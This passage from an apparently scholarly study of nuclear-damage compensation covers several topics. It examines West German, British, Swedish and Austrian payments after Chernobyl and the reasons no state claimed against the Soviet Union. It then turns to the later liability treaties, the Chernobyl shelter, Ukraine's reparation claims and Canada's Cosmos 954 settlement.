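The West German government issued a guideline for the payments on 21 May. A junior agriculture minister explained the procedure the next day in a written answer printed in the Bundestag's *Schriftliche Fragen* (1986). Farmers filled in a short form, which was still being printed on 22 May, and handed it to a local office chosen by their state government. Experts there assessed the damage immediately. The Federal Office of Administration in Cologne then decided the claim and paid it. It used flat rates for milk and leafy vegetables where it could, so that officials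 did not have to calculate each farm's loss separately.

By 16 June the office had received 30,392 applications and paid DM 38.7 million, or about DM 1,270 per application. By October it had paid DM 209 million under the Act.

The ex gratia payments to people outside the Act came from two further programmes. One had paid vegetable growers DM 71 million by October for losses suffered by 31 May. The other was for businesses close to insolvency, including dairies, hauliers and importers of fresh vegetables, and for seasonal farm workers who had lost their jobs. The states ran this second programme and bore a third of its cost. The federal government said it had made DM 125 million available for its share by October, though this may not all have been spent. Rejected applicants had no legal claim to money from either programme.

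The three federal sums add up to DM 405 million. In December 1986 the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency reported an estimate of more than DM 500 million for all the programmes, including the states' share. No final total exists because the government has never closed the scheme. In July 2025 the Federal Office of Administration's *Ausgleichszahlung nach § 38 Abs. 2 Atomgesetz*, a guide for applicants, still explained how to claim for game too radioactive to sell.

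### British sheep farmers

Britain had no equivalent of section 38, but it had compensated farmers near Windscale, the Cumbrian nuclear site now called Sellafield, after the fire there in 1957 (Batten 2011). For compensation in the first year after Chernobyl, Batten cites the scientist Zhores Medvedev's figure of more than £4 million.

The new scheme began in July 1986, the same month Britain reserved its right to claim against the Soviet Union. By the end of March 1995 farmers had received £11,567,729, according to Hansard (1995). Of this, £7.5 million went to Wales, £2.5 million to Scotland, £1.3 million to England and £240,000 to Northern Ireland. A Welsh Office minister told Parliament that most of the Welsh money covered the cost of monitoring and marking animals before farmers moved them (Hansard, 1995). Britain therefore paid farmers largely for the trouble of complying with the restrictions,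 whereas the main German scheme paid for lost milk and vegetables.

The total had reached £12,096,842 by 31 January 1996 (Hansard, 1996), or about £1,230 for each farm originally under restriction, spread over nearly ten years. *Chernobyl compensation for Welsh farmers nears £9m* (Brady, 1998) reports that payments in Wales alone had passed £8.9 million by April 1998.

The restrictions lasted far longer than anyone had suggested in 1986. Wearne (2012), in *The Removal of Post-Chernobyl Sheep Controls*, a paper for the board of the Food Standards Agency, counts 9,800 farms and more than 4 million sheep under restriction at the start. Scotland still had 36 restricted farms in May 1996 (Hansard, 1996). Officials lifted the last controls in Northern Ireland in 2000 and in Scotland in 2010. In March 2012, 327 farms in north Wales and 8 in Cumbria were still restricted.

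Farmers on this remaining land received £1.30 for each sheep that officials monitored, to cover the work of gathering and holding the flock. The rate had not changed since 1986, although prices had more than doubled. In Farmers Weekly's *Still facing the fallout*, one farmer said that it did not cover the work. Total payments fell from about £630,000 a year in 1995 to about £335,000 by 2012, when the monitoring cost the agency another £320,000 a year. If payments fell steadily between those dates, British farmers received somewhere near £20 million in all.

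The Food Standards Agency allowed farmers to move their sheep without monitoring from 1 June 2012, almost 26 years after the first restrictions. Britain had said it would assess the full damage before claiming compensation, so a claim for the farmers' losses would not have been ready until more than twenty years after the Soviet Union dissolved.

### Reindeer herders and Austrian milk powder

Sweden first set money aside for people who had lost income, then gave the payments a legal basis in two ordinances, in force from 1 April 1987. The Nuclear Energy Agency lists reindeer herders, farmers, vegetable growers, hunters, fishermen, and people who picked berries and mushrooms for a living among those who could apply. They could recover extra costs as well as lost income. The ordinances covered losses from the accident itself and from measures taken to protect health, so a herder did not have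 to show which had made his meat unsaleable, a question that would have been central to a dispute with Moscow.

Norway had fewer carcasses to pay for after it raised its limit for reindeer meat in November 1986. The change also let herders keep selling their meat, which mattered to Sami families whose way of life depended on it. Sweden's higher limit of 1987 had a similar effect.

Austria paid from its disaster fund under a finance ministry ordinance of December 1987. A decision published by the legal database JUSLINE concerns 213,475 kilograms of milk powder stored in Upper Austria. In August 1998 an applicant asked the federal government to pay 75 per cent of its share of the disposal costs, or about 1.4 million schillings, but the authority refused.

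### The cost to taxpayers

The table covers West Germany and Britain, with all sums converted at average 1986 exchange rates of about DM 2.17 and £0.68 to the dollar.

| Payments | Amount | US dollars |
|---|---|---|
| West Germany, under the Atomic Energy Act, to October 1986 | DM 209 million | 96 million |
| West Germany, to vegetable growers, to October 1986 | DM 71 million | 33 million |
| West Germany, federal money made available for other hardship | DM 125 million | 58 million |
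| West Germany, total expected in December 1986 | over DM 500 million | over 230 million |
| Britain, first year | over £4 million | about 6 million |
| Britain, to January 1996 | £12.1 million | 18 million |

The expected total in West Germany was about 0.2 per cent of the federal government's 1986 spending of about DM 260 billion. It was half of what the Atomic Energy Act allowed, and about a fifth of what the Soviet authorities said they had paid their own evacuees. In Britain, the first year's payments to sheep farmers were roughly £1 in every £40,000 of public spending, which was about £160 billion a year.

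Neither government needed Soviet money to balance its accounts, though the German sum was large enough to be worth recovering if that had been easy. The British sum was so small that a few years of litigation might have used up much of it.

### Whether payment reduced the pressure to claim

When a government compensates its farmers, it spreads a heavy loss for a few people across the whole population, so each person bears very little. The expected German total came to about DM 8 per resident, and the British payments up to 1996 came to about 20 pence per resident. Until Bonn paid him, a dairy farmer who had poured away his milk had good reason to demand that the government pursue Moscow. After that, the loss fell on taxpayers, who would hardly have noticed it.

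The West German government presented payment as a remedy for the harm. It told the Greens that recent events had shown the country's nuclear compensation rules to be practical and appropriate, and that citizens could count on fair treatment. The government was defending nuclear power against a party that wanted to abolish it, and prompt payment helped its case whether or not Moscow ever reimbursed it.

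Later disputes over losses were mostly between victims and their own authorities. Between May 1995 and May 1996, members of the British parliament asked at least five questions about what farmers had received or how long the restrictions would last. When one of them asked for the total cost of the accident to Britain, the minister's answer (Hansard 1996) dealt mainly with sheep farming and gave the sum paid in compensation. In 2012, according to Wearne, some Welsh farmers opposed ending the controls because they feared that shoppers would lose confidence in Welsh lamb. The Austrian applicant with the milk powder, whose bill was still unpaid twelve years after the accident, sent it to the Austrian authorities.

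The private suits against the Soviet Union also suggest that farmers were less likely to sue when their own government would compensate them, though there were very few of them. The farmers who threatened or began proceedings in May 1986 were in Italy and Belgium, which had no law like section 38. In West Germany, the case that reached the courts in Bonn was brought by a child over a garden. West German farmers had lost far more, but they could apply to their own government for compensation.

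However, paying its farmers put a government in a better position to claim, because it could show exactly what it had spent. West Germany had tens of thousands of applications on file under a law that required proof of cause, and experts had assessed the losses at the time. Soviet lawyers could still have raised the local remedies rule, but they would have found it hard to call the sums speculative.

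Paying compensation also gives a government, like an insurer, a motive to recover the money. The West German demand that Malone describes was based on the government's duty to compensate farmers. In Britain, Dafydd Elis Thomas linked a claim to the cost of the sheep payments. Michael Jopling, who raised the subject again in 1996, had been agriculture minister when the sheep scheme began.

The West German and British governments knew their losses but did not use them to seek compensation, which counts against the reply. The West German government reported to parliament in November 1986 that it had already paid DM 280 million to farmers and vegetable growers. In the next passage it discussed claims against the Soviet Union but did not say that it wanted this money back. The British government gave Parliament a cost figure exact to the pound in February 1996, a month after explaining why it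 had thought a claim unrealistic.

The evidence therefore suggests that domestic payments were only one of the reasons no state brought a claim, because they weakened the pressure to do so. That evidence is circumstantial, since neither British nor West German ministers mentioned the payments when they explained their decisions. Italy also brought no claim, even though its unpaid farmers said they were losing money every day and one of them had gone to court.

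## Why governments preferred new treaties to a claim

In May 1986 farmers in Italy and Austria urged their governments to sue the Soviet Union, according to a press report that Malone cites. On 15 May the European Parliament called on Moscow to compensate farmers in Western Europe, but no government sued. Some may have feared setting a precedent that other countries could use against them, or remembered the fallout from their own weapons tests. Others may have wanted Soviet cooperation more than money. Governments may also have doubted that Moscow would pay, the only one of these reasons that Britain and West Germany gave officially.

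### Fear of a precedent

A government that won compensation for windborne pollution would have strengthened a rule that its neighbours could then use against it. Britain appears to have worried about such claims over its pollution from coal. On 30 June 1986 the news agency UPI reported that the agriculture minister had said Britain was considering a claim against the Soviet Union. According to the dispatch, which Malone cites, the government hesitated because Scandinavian countries might then claim against Britain for acid rain.

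Governments had reason to worry that a claim against Moscow could be turned against them. Sulphur from British power stations, for example, drifted across the North Sea and acidified lakes in Norway and Sweden, and in 1985 Britain had refused to sign a protocol committing countries to cut sulphur emissions by 30 per cent. If Britain had relied on the Trail Smelter case against Moscow, Norway could have relied on it against Britain. The case would have suited Norway better because the smelter also emitted sulphur dioxide.

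Britain still reserved its rights ten days after the UPI report. The only evidence for the worry about acid rain is a single press report, and Sir Nicholas Bonsor did not mention acid rain when he explained the decision not to claim in 1996.

Governments may also have feared setting a precedent for reactor accidents, but this is an inference. British officials did consider the possibility of an accident at home. The Margaret Thatcher Foundation's catalogue *Disasters (Chernobyl)* (2017) summarises papers from the Prime Minister's file. On 3 May 1986, her office passed on advice for the Tokyo summit, where Western leaders were about to discuss Chernobyl. The advice, from the government's chief scientific adviser, was to avoid saying that a similar accident could not happen in Britain. Walter Marshall, who ran the state electricity company, described the refuelling of some British reactors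 as "comparable in concept". The summaries do not connect the advice with compensation, but it gave ministers who had read it a reason not to argue that states are strictly liable for reactor accidents.

Governments later had a chance to write a rule on state liability for future accidents. Šoljan (1998) describes the discussions at the IAEA in *Modernization of the International Regime of Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage*. In February 1987, the IAEA's governing board asked the staff to consider whether states needed a new treaty on their own liability. A draft resolution in 1988 called for more work on "international liability", but delegates feared that debating state liability would distract governments from improving civil liability. The final text referred only to "liability for damage arising from a nuclear accident".

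A committee set up in 1990 discussed state liability. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, supporters of the idea argued that only a state could pay for another Chernobyl. The negotiators kept the operator liable and added some public money. Their reluctance to make states liable is documented, but they did not say it was because their own governments might have to pay.

Fear of a precedent does not explain why Norway made no claim. Norway had no nuclear power stations, and a ruling against the Soviet Union would have helped it seek compensation from Britain for acid rain.

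### Fallout from weapons tests

Britain and France had themselves spread fallout by testing nuclear weapons. Together with the United States, the Soviet Union and China, they carried out more than 500 atmospheric tests between 1945 and 1980. By UNSCEAR's estimates, these tests released about eleven times as much caesium-137 as Chernobyl, though the fallout spread around the world. Pollen, Kanhoush and colleagues (2026) count more than 1,200 American and French tests by 1996, including underground ones, at four main sites in Nevada, the Marshall Islands, the Algerian Sahara and French Polynesia.

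In May 1973 Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice over its atmospheric tests in the Pacific. They wanted the tests stopped and did not ask for money. France refused to take part, arguing that it had never accepted the Court's jurisdiction over national defence. In June the Court made an interim order requiring France to avoid tests that deposited fallout on the two countries' territory. France went on testing that summer and the next. It then announced that it would test only underground, and in December 1974 the Court held by nine votes to six that this promise was binding and left nothing to decide. The Court never ruled on whether causing fallout in another country is unlawful.

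The French government had argued that its nuclear tests broke no rule because nobody had shown that they caused damage. Australia argued that depositing fallout on its territory without consent violated its sovereignty, whether or not the fallout did harm. France could hardly have used Australia's argument against the Soviet Union in 1986, but it could have claimed compensation for destroyed food without contradicting itself, because it could prove that damage.

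The idea that past nuclear tests discouraged claims is an inference, and a fairly weak one. It could apply to Britain and France, but West Germany, Sweden, Austria and Italy had never tested a nuclear weapon. The Nordic countries had been exposed to fallout from other countries' tests. In October 1961 several of them sponsored a United Nations resolution appealing to the Soviet Union not to explode a 50-megaton bomb in the Arctic. The Soviet Union exploded it three days after the vote, and the Nordic sponsors made no claim over the fallout. By 1986 they had long responded to fallout by protesting rather than seeking compensation.

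After Chernobyl, the nuclear powers kept their weapons out of the new treaty on notifying other countries of nuclear accidents. The IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, a collection of the statements governments made on signing, records India's disappointment that the treaty did not cover weapons accidents and tests. India signed because the five nuclear powers had given a "solemn assurance" to report all accidents.

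### Soviet openness and better relations

Governments wanted information from Moscow. On 29 April the Foreign Office told the British embassy there to demand it. The next day Margaret Thatcher expressed great sympathy to the Soviet ambassador but regretted how little his government had said. When Soviet officials later gave Western ambassadors new information, the embassy welcomed this as a "small step", according to the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's summary of its telegram. The embassy found no real hint of an apology in Mikhail Gorbachev's speech about the accident. By the Vienna meeting in August, British diplomats were reporting "serious and well-prepared presentations by the Soviet experts", according to another summary in the foundation's catalogue.

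The West German government had a practical reason to want this cooperation. In its report of November 1986, it counted about 370 nuclear power stations in 26 countries, only 21 of them in West Germany. Closing the German ones would not have protected Germans from an accident elsewhere. The Soviet Union had put 15 reactors of the Chernobyl type into service, and in Vienna it announced immediate measures to make them safer. West Germany needed Soviet engineers to carry out those measures and Soviet officials to keep answering technical questions.

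A claim could have put this at risk. The Soviet experts in Vienna described the operators' mistakes in detail, which would have been valuable evidence of negligence, and Soviet lawyers expecting a lawsuit would have had good reason to keep them quiet. But no published document shows a government giving up a claim in exchange for information. Thatcher also did not take every chance to get information, and on 8 May she rejected her energy secretary Peter Walker's proposal to go to Moscow for a briefing.

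The evidence that governments wanted to protect wider relations is also mixed. Britain and West Germany both raised the subject in 1986, so neither thought it too sensitive to mention. Heads of government may have been more reluctant to raise it. In October 1989 the Welsh nationalist Dafydd Wigley asked whether Thatcher would discuss hill farmers' losses with Gorbachev at their next meeting. The reply in Hansard (1989) was that she "did not raise this issue" when they met the month before, with no reason given. By then Britain's payments to farmers were small, and Thatcher and Gorbachev had arms control and upheaval in Eastern Europe to discuss.

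European governments could have reduced the diplomatic damage by claiming together. Britain took over the presidency of the European Community's Council of Ministers in July 1986. That month Charles Kennedy, a Scottish member of parliament, asked the agriculture minister what talks he had held with other member states about compensation for farmers' losses, and the minister answered, "None to date" (Hansard, 1986).

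### Doubt that Moscow would pay

The best documented reason is that governments doubted the Soviet Union would pay. West Germany cited the Soviet refusal to recognise claims in November 1986, and Britain said in 1996 that it had been unrealistic to expect payment. The doubt was reasonable, because the Soviet government denied that it had caused the losses, and it was short of foreign currency after oil prices roughly halved in 1986.

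Britain had recent experience of claims against Moscow. On 15 July 1986, five days after reserving its rights over Chernobyl, it signed an agreement with the Soviet Union to settle property and financial claims from before 1939. Many of these came from British investors whose Russian bonds had become worthless after the 1917 revolution. Britain compensated them from Russian assets that had been frozen in London for decades, and the Soviet Union sent no new money.

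That agreement supports the government's doubt about payment, but it also makes that doubt a weaker reason for not claiming. Britain had kept the old claims alive for almost seventy years, with little prospect of payment for most of that time. It could have presented a claim over Chernobyl and waited in the same way. Doubt about payment therefore does not fully explain why no government claimed compensation.

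### Austria and other countries without nuclear power

Austria had much less reason than Britain to fear a precedent. It had no nuclear weapons, and in a 1978 referendum its voters had narrowly rejected opening the nuclear power station built at Zwentendorf on the Danube. Yet its government did no more than protect its legal position.

Austria shared the other difficulties, including the lack of a court, and had its own reasons for caution. The Soviet Union supplied most of Austria's natural gas and was one of the four powers that had restored its independence in 1955, after which Austria declared itself permanently neutral. These facts may have influenced Austria's decision, but that is an inference.

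Austria chose to work for stronger liability rules. According to Šoljan, it was one of six sponsors of the IAEA's 1988 resolution on liability, together with Egypt, Italy, East Germany, Hungary and Poland. Three of those were Soviet allies, so future liability did not divide East from West as a claim over Chernobyl would have. But Austria wanted more than the existing conventions offered and did not join them. In 1999 it passed its own law, which made liability for nuclear damage unlimited and allowed victims to sue in Austria.

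Poland had no operating nuclear power stations. Malone reports that the European Community's import ban cost Poland $1 million in May 1986 alone. The Polish government depended on Soviet support, which is probably enough to explain why it made no claim.

### The notification and assistance conventions

The new treaties came quickly. Experts drafted two conventions in Vienna between 21 July and 15 August 1986, and the IAEA's members adopted both on 26 September. West Germany and 50 other states signed them that day. The Soviet Union also signed and promised to apply them before they came into force.

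The Convention on Early Notification requires a state to report a nuclear accident promptly to the countries it may affect, directly or through the IAEA. The report must include the time, place and nature of the accident and any information that could help limit the harm. If the Soviet Union had done this on 26 April, Sweden would have known about the release two days earlier, and dairy farmers would have had time to act.

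Pelzer doubts that the convention would have made the Soviet Union report the accident. The duty to report applies only to a release that crosses or may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". In his view, this lets the state where the accident happens decide whether it must report. The Soviet Union maintained after Chernobyl that the release had no harmful effects abroad, so he thinks it would probably have stayed silent and still complied with the convention. He concludes that the convention binds only "the willing", who would probably have told their neighbours anyway.

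Pelzer is right about the practical effect, but his reading of the text is debatable. The convention does not say that the accident state's opinion is final, and a release that "may" matter abroad is enough. An affected country could argue that a burning reactor with no containment plainly met that test. But it might have no tribunal to hear the argument, because a party can take a dispute to arbitration or the International Court only if neither side has opted out. The Soviet Union opted out when it signed, as did the United States, France and China, according to the declarations published by the IAEA. Italy objected to the limited duty from the start and said that states should report every accident, including those with no effects abroad.

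When a Soviet nuclear submarine had an accident in October 1986, Moscow quickly informed the United States and the IAEA. The West German government took this as proof that Moscow seriously intended to apply the new rules. A later case, however, supports Pelzer. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses nuclear fuel, but Russia denied having had an accident. The amounts were too small to endanger anyone in Europe, so Russia could also have argued that it had no duty to report.

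The second convention, on assistance, would have changed even less. It lets a country ask for help and requires others to decide promptly whether to give it. Pelzer points out that countries could do this without a treaty. An earlier, stronger draft would have required them to use their "best endeavours" to help, but Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA, said that it "does not go very far". In 1986 Soviet officials asked Swedish and West German experts how to put out a graphite fire but did not request a large international operation.

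Neither convention deals with compensation for the accident itself or sets safety standards. *IAEA General Conference* (Hayns, 1986), a report by a UK Atomic Energy Authority official, describes a closed meeting of safety specialists a week after the conventions were adopted. A senior IAEA official hoped to make the agency's safety standards legally binding, but several countries strongly resisted. They said the standards were a minimum that countries had agreed on so as not to embarrass any of them. Sweden wanted binding numerical limits. Governments were more willing to promise information about accidents than to accept outside rules for their own reactors.

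### Liability treaties since 1988

Governments then turned to the liability conventions, which had helped no one after Chernobyl. The Joint Protocol of 1988 links the Paris and Vienna Conventions. Victims in a country that belongs to one convention can claim compensation for an accident in a country that belongs to the other, if both countries have joined the protocol.

If the protocol had existed in 1986, and the Soviet Union had joined both it and the Vienna Convention, a Bavarian dairy farmer could have sued the operator of Chernobyl in a Soviet court. But the protocol let more victims claim without raising the minimum liability of 5 million gold dollars they would share. Šoljan thinks this made the protocol less attractive.

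The Vienna Protocol of 1997 raised the minimum compensation to 300 million Special Drawing Rights, although countries could make only 100 million available for up to fifteen years. It extended the period for claims over death and injury from ten years to thirty. It also covers damage wherever it occurs, except that a member may exclude any non-member country that has nuclear plants and does not offer equivalent rights to the member's victims. Under these rules, Austria would have been covered in 1986 even without joining.

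The protocol would also have helped farmers to recover the cost of precautions and some lost income, depending on the law of the court that heard the case. Insurers had warned that unless an authority had ordered the precautions, people might claim for almost anything, including going on holiday. The new rules also let people claim for precautions against a "grave and imminent threat" as well as an actual release, and Ukrainian delegates feared that neighbouring countries would see the ruined reactor at Chernobyl as such a threat.

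At 1986 exchange rates, 300 million Special Drawing Rights were worth about $350 million. West Germany alone expected to pay its farmers and businesses over $230 million, and the Soviet authorities reported paying evacuees $1.12 billion. If a court had divided the minimum between those two groups in proportion to their losses, each would have recovered about 26 per cent of what it lost. That is far more than the 1963 convention would have guaranteed, but the calculation leaves out every other country and the victims of radiation sickness, who would have had priority.

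The Convention on Supplementary Compensation, adopted at the same time, adds an international fund. When the first 300 million runs out, all members contribute, mainly in proportion to their nuclear capacity. The negotiators expected the fund to provide about another 300 million if all the main nuclear countries joined. Half of it is normally reserved for victims outside the country where the accident happened. Had the fund existed in 1986, up to about $175 million would have been reserved for victims outside the Soviet Union, but West German and American taxpayers would have provided part of that money. The convention protects foreign victims by sharing the cost among countries with reactors, rather than making the responsible state pay all of it.

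Membership has fallen well short of what the negotiators hoped for:

| Treaty | In force since | Members in 2025 | Russia | Ukraine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Notification Convention | October 1986 | about 130 | yes | yes |
| Assistance Convention | February 1987 | about 130 | yes | yes |
| Joint Protocol | April 1992 | about 30 | no | yes |
| Vienna Protocol | October 2003 | about 15 | no | no |
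| Convention on Supplementary Compensation | April 2015 | 11 | no | no |

The treaties that cost governments least have by far the most members. Julia Schwartz, writing in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's volume, thinks many countries found the new minimum liability too high. Some also considered it unfair to reserve money for foreign victims. The United States, Canada, India and Japan have joined the supplementary convention, but Romania is the only EU country to do so. Most Western European countries preferred to strengthen their own system, the Paris Convention. Since January 2022, the revised version has required operators to cover at least €700 million.

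Russia, which still runs reactors of the Chernobyl type, joined the original Vienna Convention in 2005 but none of the three later liability treaties. If one of those reactors contaminated Finland today, a Finnish farmer would have no more right to compensation under a treaty than in 1986. An Estonian farmer could sue in a Russian court, because Estonia belongs to the Vienna Convention. Both could claim after an accident in Ukraine, thanks to the Joint Protocol. Suttenberg finds the liability system generally effective for accidents that stay within one country but much less clear for those that cross a border.

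All these treaties apply only to future accidents, so they could not help anyone who had lost money in 1986. None requires a state to pay simply because its reactor caused damage abroad. They gave governments a way to respond to Chernobyl without accusing the Soviet Union or accepting a similar liability themselves.

### Paying for the shelter

Western governments eventually paid to contain the damaged reactor. Soviet workers had enclosed it in steel and concrete by November 1986, but they built the structure in a hurry and it began to deteriorate. In 1995 the Group of Seven leading industrial countries and the European Commission agreed with Ukraine to help close the rest of the power station, and in 1997 donors set up a fund at the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development for a new shelter.

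The whole programme cost about €2.1 billion, with about €1.5 billion of that spent on a steel arch large enough to cover the old structure. Forty-five countries contributed, including Russia, and the bank added its own money. The European Union gave more than €400 million. Engineers slid the arch into place in November 2016, and Ukraine took it over in 2019. Without adjusting for inflation, the programme cost about eight times what West Germany had expected to pay in compensation after the accident.

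Countries that had never asked Moscow for compensation thus helped to pay for the clean-up. The old structure could have collapsed and released radioactive dust, and Ukraine could not afford to replace it, so donors acted out of self-interest as well as generosity. They were paying to prevent another release, whereas compensation would only have covered losses they had already absorbed.

They were also careful not to become liable themselves. Western countries that helped Russia dismantle nuclear submarines and make its power stations safer insisted on protection from liability before providing aid, according to *Liability and Western Nonproliferation Assistance to Russia* (2003). They did not want Russian victims to be able to sue if a Western contractor caused an accident.

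### Ukraine's claims against Russia

Ukraine, by contrast, is seeking reparation from Russia for the damage from its full-scale invasion. In November 2022 the United Nations General Assembly voted by 94 to 14, with 73 abstentions, that Russia must make reparation, and recommended creating a register of the damage. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, set up the register in The Hague in 2023. Since April 2024 the register has been open to claims from people, companies and the Ukrainian state for damage in Ukraine since 24 February 2022. In December 2025, 35 countries and the European Union signed a convention to create a commission that would decide how much Russia owes.

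On 14 February 2025 a drone carrying explosives hit the new shelter at Chernobyl. Ukraine said the drone was Russian, but Russia denied it. The drone tore through the arch's outer and inner cladding, and insulation smouldered for about three weeks. Radiation outside did not rise, but in December 2025 the IAEA reported that the shelter could no longer confine radioactive material as designed.

This damage falls within the register's dates and territory, so Ukraine could claim for it. It is unclear whether Ukraine has entered a claim for the shelter itself. Any such claim would belong to Ukraine, as the owner, not to the countries that paid for the arch, even if they also pay for the repairs.

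Ukraine faces two of the obstacles that West Germany cited in 1986. Russia rejects the claims, and no court can order it to pay for all the damage without its consent. But an invasion is a much clearer breach of international law than a reactor accident, and Ukraine has no good relations with Moscow to protect. Western governments have also frozen about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves, which gives claimants some hope of payment even if Russia never agrees. European governments had no comparable source of payment in 1986.

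## Claims over radioactive harm that were paid

Under an agreement reached in April 1981, five years before Chernobyl, the Soviet Union paid Canada C$3 million for radioactive contamination from Cosmos 954, a nuclear-powered satellite that had broken up above northern Canada. Canada could rely on a treaty for its claim. Japan had no treaty to rely on in 1955, when the United States paid it $2 million after fallout from a weapons test burned the crew of a fishing boat.

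### The search for Cosmos 954

Cosmos 954 tracked warships by radar for the Soviet navy. Its radar needed a lot of power and a low orbit, where large solar panels would have dragged the satellite down, so the designers gave it a small uranium reactor. At the end of the satellite's life, a rocket was supposed to lift the reactor into a much higher orbit, where it would stay for at least 250 years. According to *The "Liability Convention" in a Clash with Practice* (Pietkiewicz, 2023), ground controllers lost control of the satellite in October 1977, about six weeks after launch, and the command to lift the reactor never got through.

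The United States saw that the satellite was falling and questioned Moscow on 12 and 17 January 1978. It alerted Canada and other friendly governments on 18 January, but none of them told the public. The Soviet Union gave Canada no warning. On 24 January the satellite broke up over north-western Canada and scattered debris along a 600-kilometre strip between Great Slave Lake and Baker Lake. The Soviet ambassador said that day that his government had thought some pieces might fall near the Aleutian Islands, off Alaska, and expected only "insignificant local pollution".

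The Canadian armed forces and the Atomic Energy Control Board searched an area of 124,000 square kilometres, nearly the size of England. Transport aircraft carried radiation detectors, which kept failing in the Arctic cold. By the end of March the searchers had collected more than a hundred fragments weighing 65 kilograms in all, but almost nothing from the reactor core, which had apparently broken into particles less than a millimetre across. All but two of the fragments that Canada recovered were radioactive, and some could have killed a person, but nobody was hurt.

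The search continued after the spring thaw and ended in October. It cost Canada C$13,970,143.66, of which the government claimed C$6,041,174.70, or 43 per cent. These figures come from Canada's statement of claim, which Japan's space agency, JAXA, reproduces in its document collection *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981). Canada claimed only its extra costs, leaving out what it would have spent anyway, such as the wages of government staff. *Liability for Damage Caused by Space Debris* (1989), by Lee and Sproule, two officials of Canada's foreign ministry, attributes this to a strict reading of the treaty. The International Court of Justice later took the same approach to Costa Rica's claim for salaries.

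Canada also did not claim the roughly $3 million that the United States had spent helping with the search, or interest on its own costs. It had turned down a Soviet offer of specialists, and Moscow may have suspected that the search was partly an attempt to learn how the satellite worked. *After the Fall* (Schwartz and Berlin, 1982), a Canadian legal study of the claim, found no evidence that Canada had billed the Soviet Union for gathering intelligence.

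### The Space Liability Convention

The Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects came into force in 1972, and both countries had joined it before the crash. It makes a launching state "absolutely liable", without proof of fault, for damage its space object causes on the ground or to an aircraft in flight. A launching state is one that launches the object, arranges the launch, or provides the territory or launch site. Unlike the nuclear conventions, this one always makes a state liable, even if a private company built and launched the satellite.

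The injured state must present its claim within a year of the damage, or of identifying the launching state, although it can add losses discovered later. Canada presented its claim on 23 January 1979, one day before the first anniversary of the crash. Schwartz and Berlin's main text gives 23 March, which would have been too late, but their footnote gives 23 January. The claimant does not have to try the other state's courts first. Canada therefore did not face the local remedies rule, which might have hindered a European government's claim in 1986.

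If the two states do not settle within a year of the full claim being submitted, either can demand a claims commission. Each state appoints one member, and the two states choose the chair together. If one state refuses to take part, the UN Secretary-General can appoint the chair, who then decides the case alone. The decision is binding only if both states have agreed to that. Otherwise it is a published recommendation, which they must consider in good faith. Moscow could therefore have refused to pay even after losing, but it would have had to reject a public, reasoned finding.

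The drafters had disagreed for years about whether the convention should cover nuclear damage, but eventually accepted that it did, without changing the text. Terekhov (1992), in *International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects with Nuclear Power Sources*, points out that this view appeared explicitly in a 1976 book edited by the chief Soviet negotiator. In 1978, the Soviet government could hardly argue that a reactor in orbit fell outside the convention.

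### From the claim to the settlement

Canada reserved its rights on 8 February 1978, two weeks after Cosmos 954 crashed, and announced on 28 February that it intended to claim. The Soviet Union complained that Canada had searched without Soviet specialists, and said it did not want the debris back. In a note of 31 May, it answered some of Canada's technical questions and confirmed that the debris came from Cosmos 954, so the two governments never had to argue about the source. The Soviet Union also said that the radiation was generally safe for the population, and that it would have stopped searching if the satellite had fallen on Soviet territory. Moscow made much the same argument about European food restrictions in 1986.

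Canada based its claim mainly on the convention, but also on general international law. It argued that the satellite had violated its sovereignty simply by entering its territory, and that absolute liability had become a general principle for highly dangerous activities, especially those that use nuclear energy. A European government could have used the liability argument over Chernobyl if the Soviet Union had ever accepted it. Schwartz and Berlin thought the claim for mere entry was "extremely weak" because the precedents on pollution stressed actual harm. They also thought Canada could not go beyond the convention once it had chosen to use it.

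In May 1979 the Soviet Union replied by pointing to treaty provisions that require states to return astronauts and space objects that land on their territory by accident. Canada was still waiting for a full response at the end of October. The two governments held three rounds of talks in February, June and November 1980. The talks began at about the time Canada became entitled to demand a commission, and its statement of claim had already reserved the right to seek interest and the commission's costs. The prospect of a commission may have helped persuade the Soviet Union to negotiate, but neither government has published the records of the talks.

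The talks continued despite poor relations between the two countries. Soviet troops had entered Afghanistan in December 1979, and Canada boycotted the Moscow Olympics the following summer. On 2 April 1981, in Moscow, the Canadian ambassador and a Soviet deputy foreign minister signed a protocol of three short articles. The Soviet Union would pay C$3 million "in full and final settlement of all matters" connected with the satellite's disintegration. This was just under half of the claim and about 21 per cent of what Canada had spent on the search.

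The protocol did not admit liability or mention the convention. Lee and Sproule deny that the result shows the convention to be inadequate. They say Canada considered earlier lump-sum settlements, whether to prolong the talks, and political factors they do not specify. Canada had also given up its right to claim for debris it might find later, though it had not found most of the reactor core.

### Whether clean-up costs counted as damage

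The convention defines damage as death, injury or other harm to health, or loss of or damage to property. The satellite had injured nobody and destroyed no buildings, so Canada had to show that the cost of the search fell within this definition. It argued that radioactive debris had damaged property by making part of its territory unfit for use, and that it had a duty to limit the harm.

Peter Haanappel, a space lawyer who wrote about the crash in 1978, disagreed. He thought Canada had spent its money on preventing damage that might have happened later, and that no "stretch of the imagination" could bring those costs within the convention. Schwartz and Berlin answered that someone who puts out a fire in his house can recover the cost, because he has limited the damage. They argued that it would be perverse to refuse payment to a neighbour who digs a trench and stops the fire before it reaches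 his own house, because the law would then reward people for waiting until their property caught fire.

They gave a second example to account for the many flights that found nothing. If an army strays across a border while practising with landmines and cannot remember where it laid them, the whole area is unsafe until somebody has searched it, even if it contains only a few mines. The cost of searching the empty fields is therefore part of the damage. This argument fits Cosmos 954 well, because Canada could not have known which lakes and forests were safe without searching them. It would also have helped a European government recover the cost of testing milk that turned out to be clean.

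Terekhov, a Soviet-trained lawyer at the United Nations, thought the answer depended on whether land counts as property or as part of the environment. The convention does not mention the environment. He concluded that the Soviet payment was ex gratia and not made under the convention. As evidence, he noted that the protocol does not even use the word "compensation". Lee and Sproule had also written that the two sides settled without agreeing on the legal questions.

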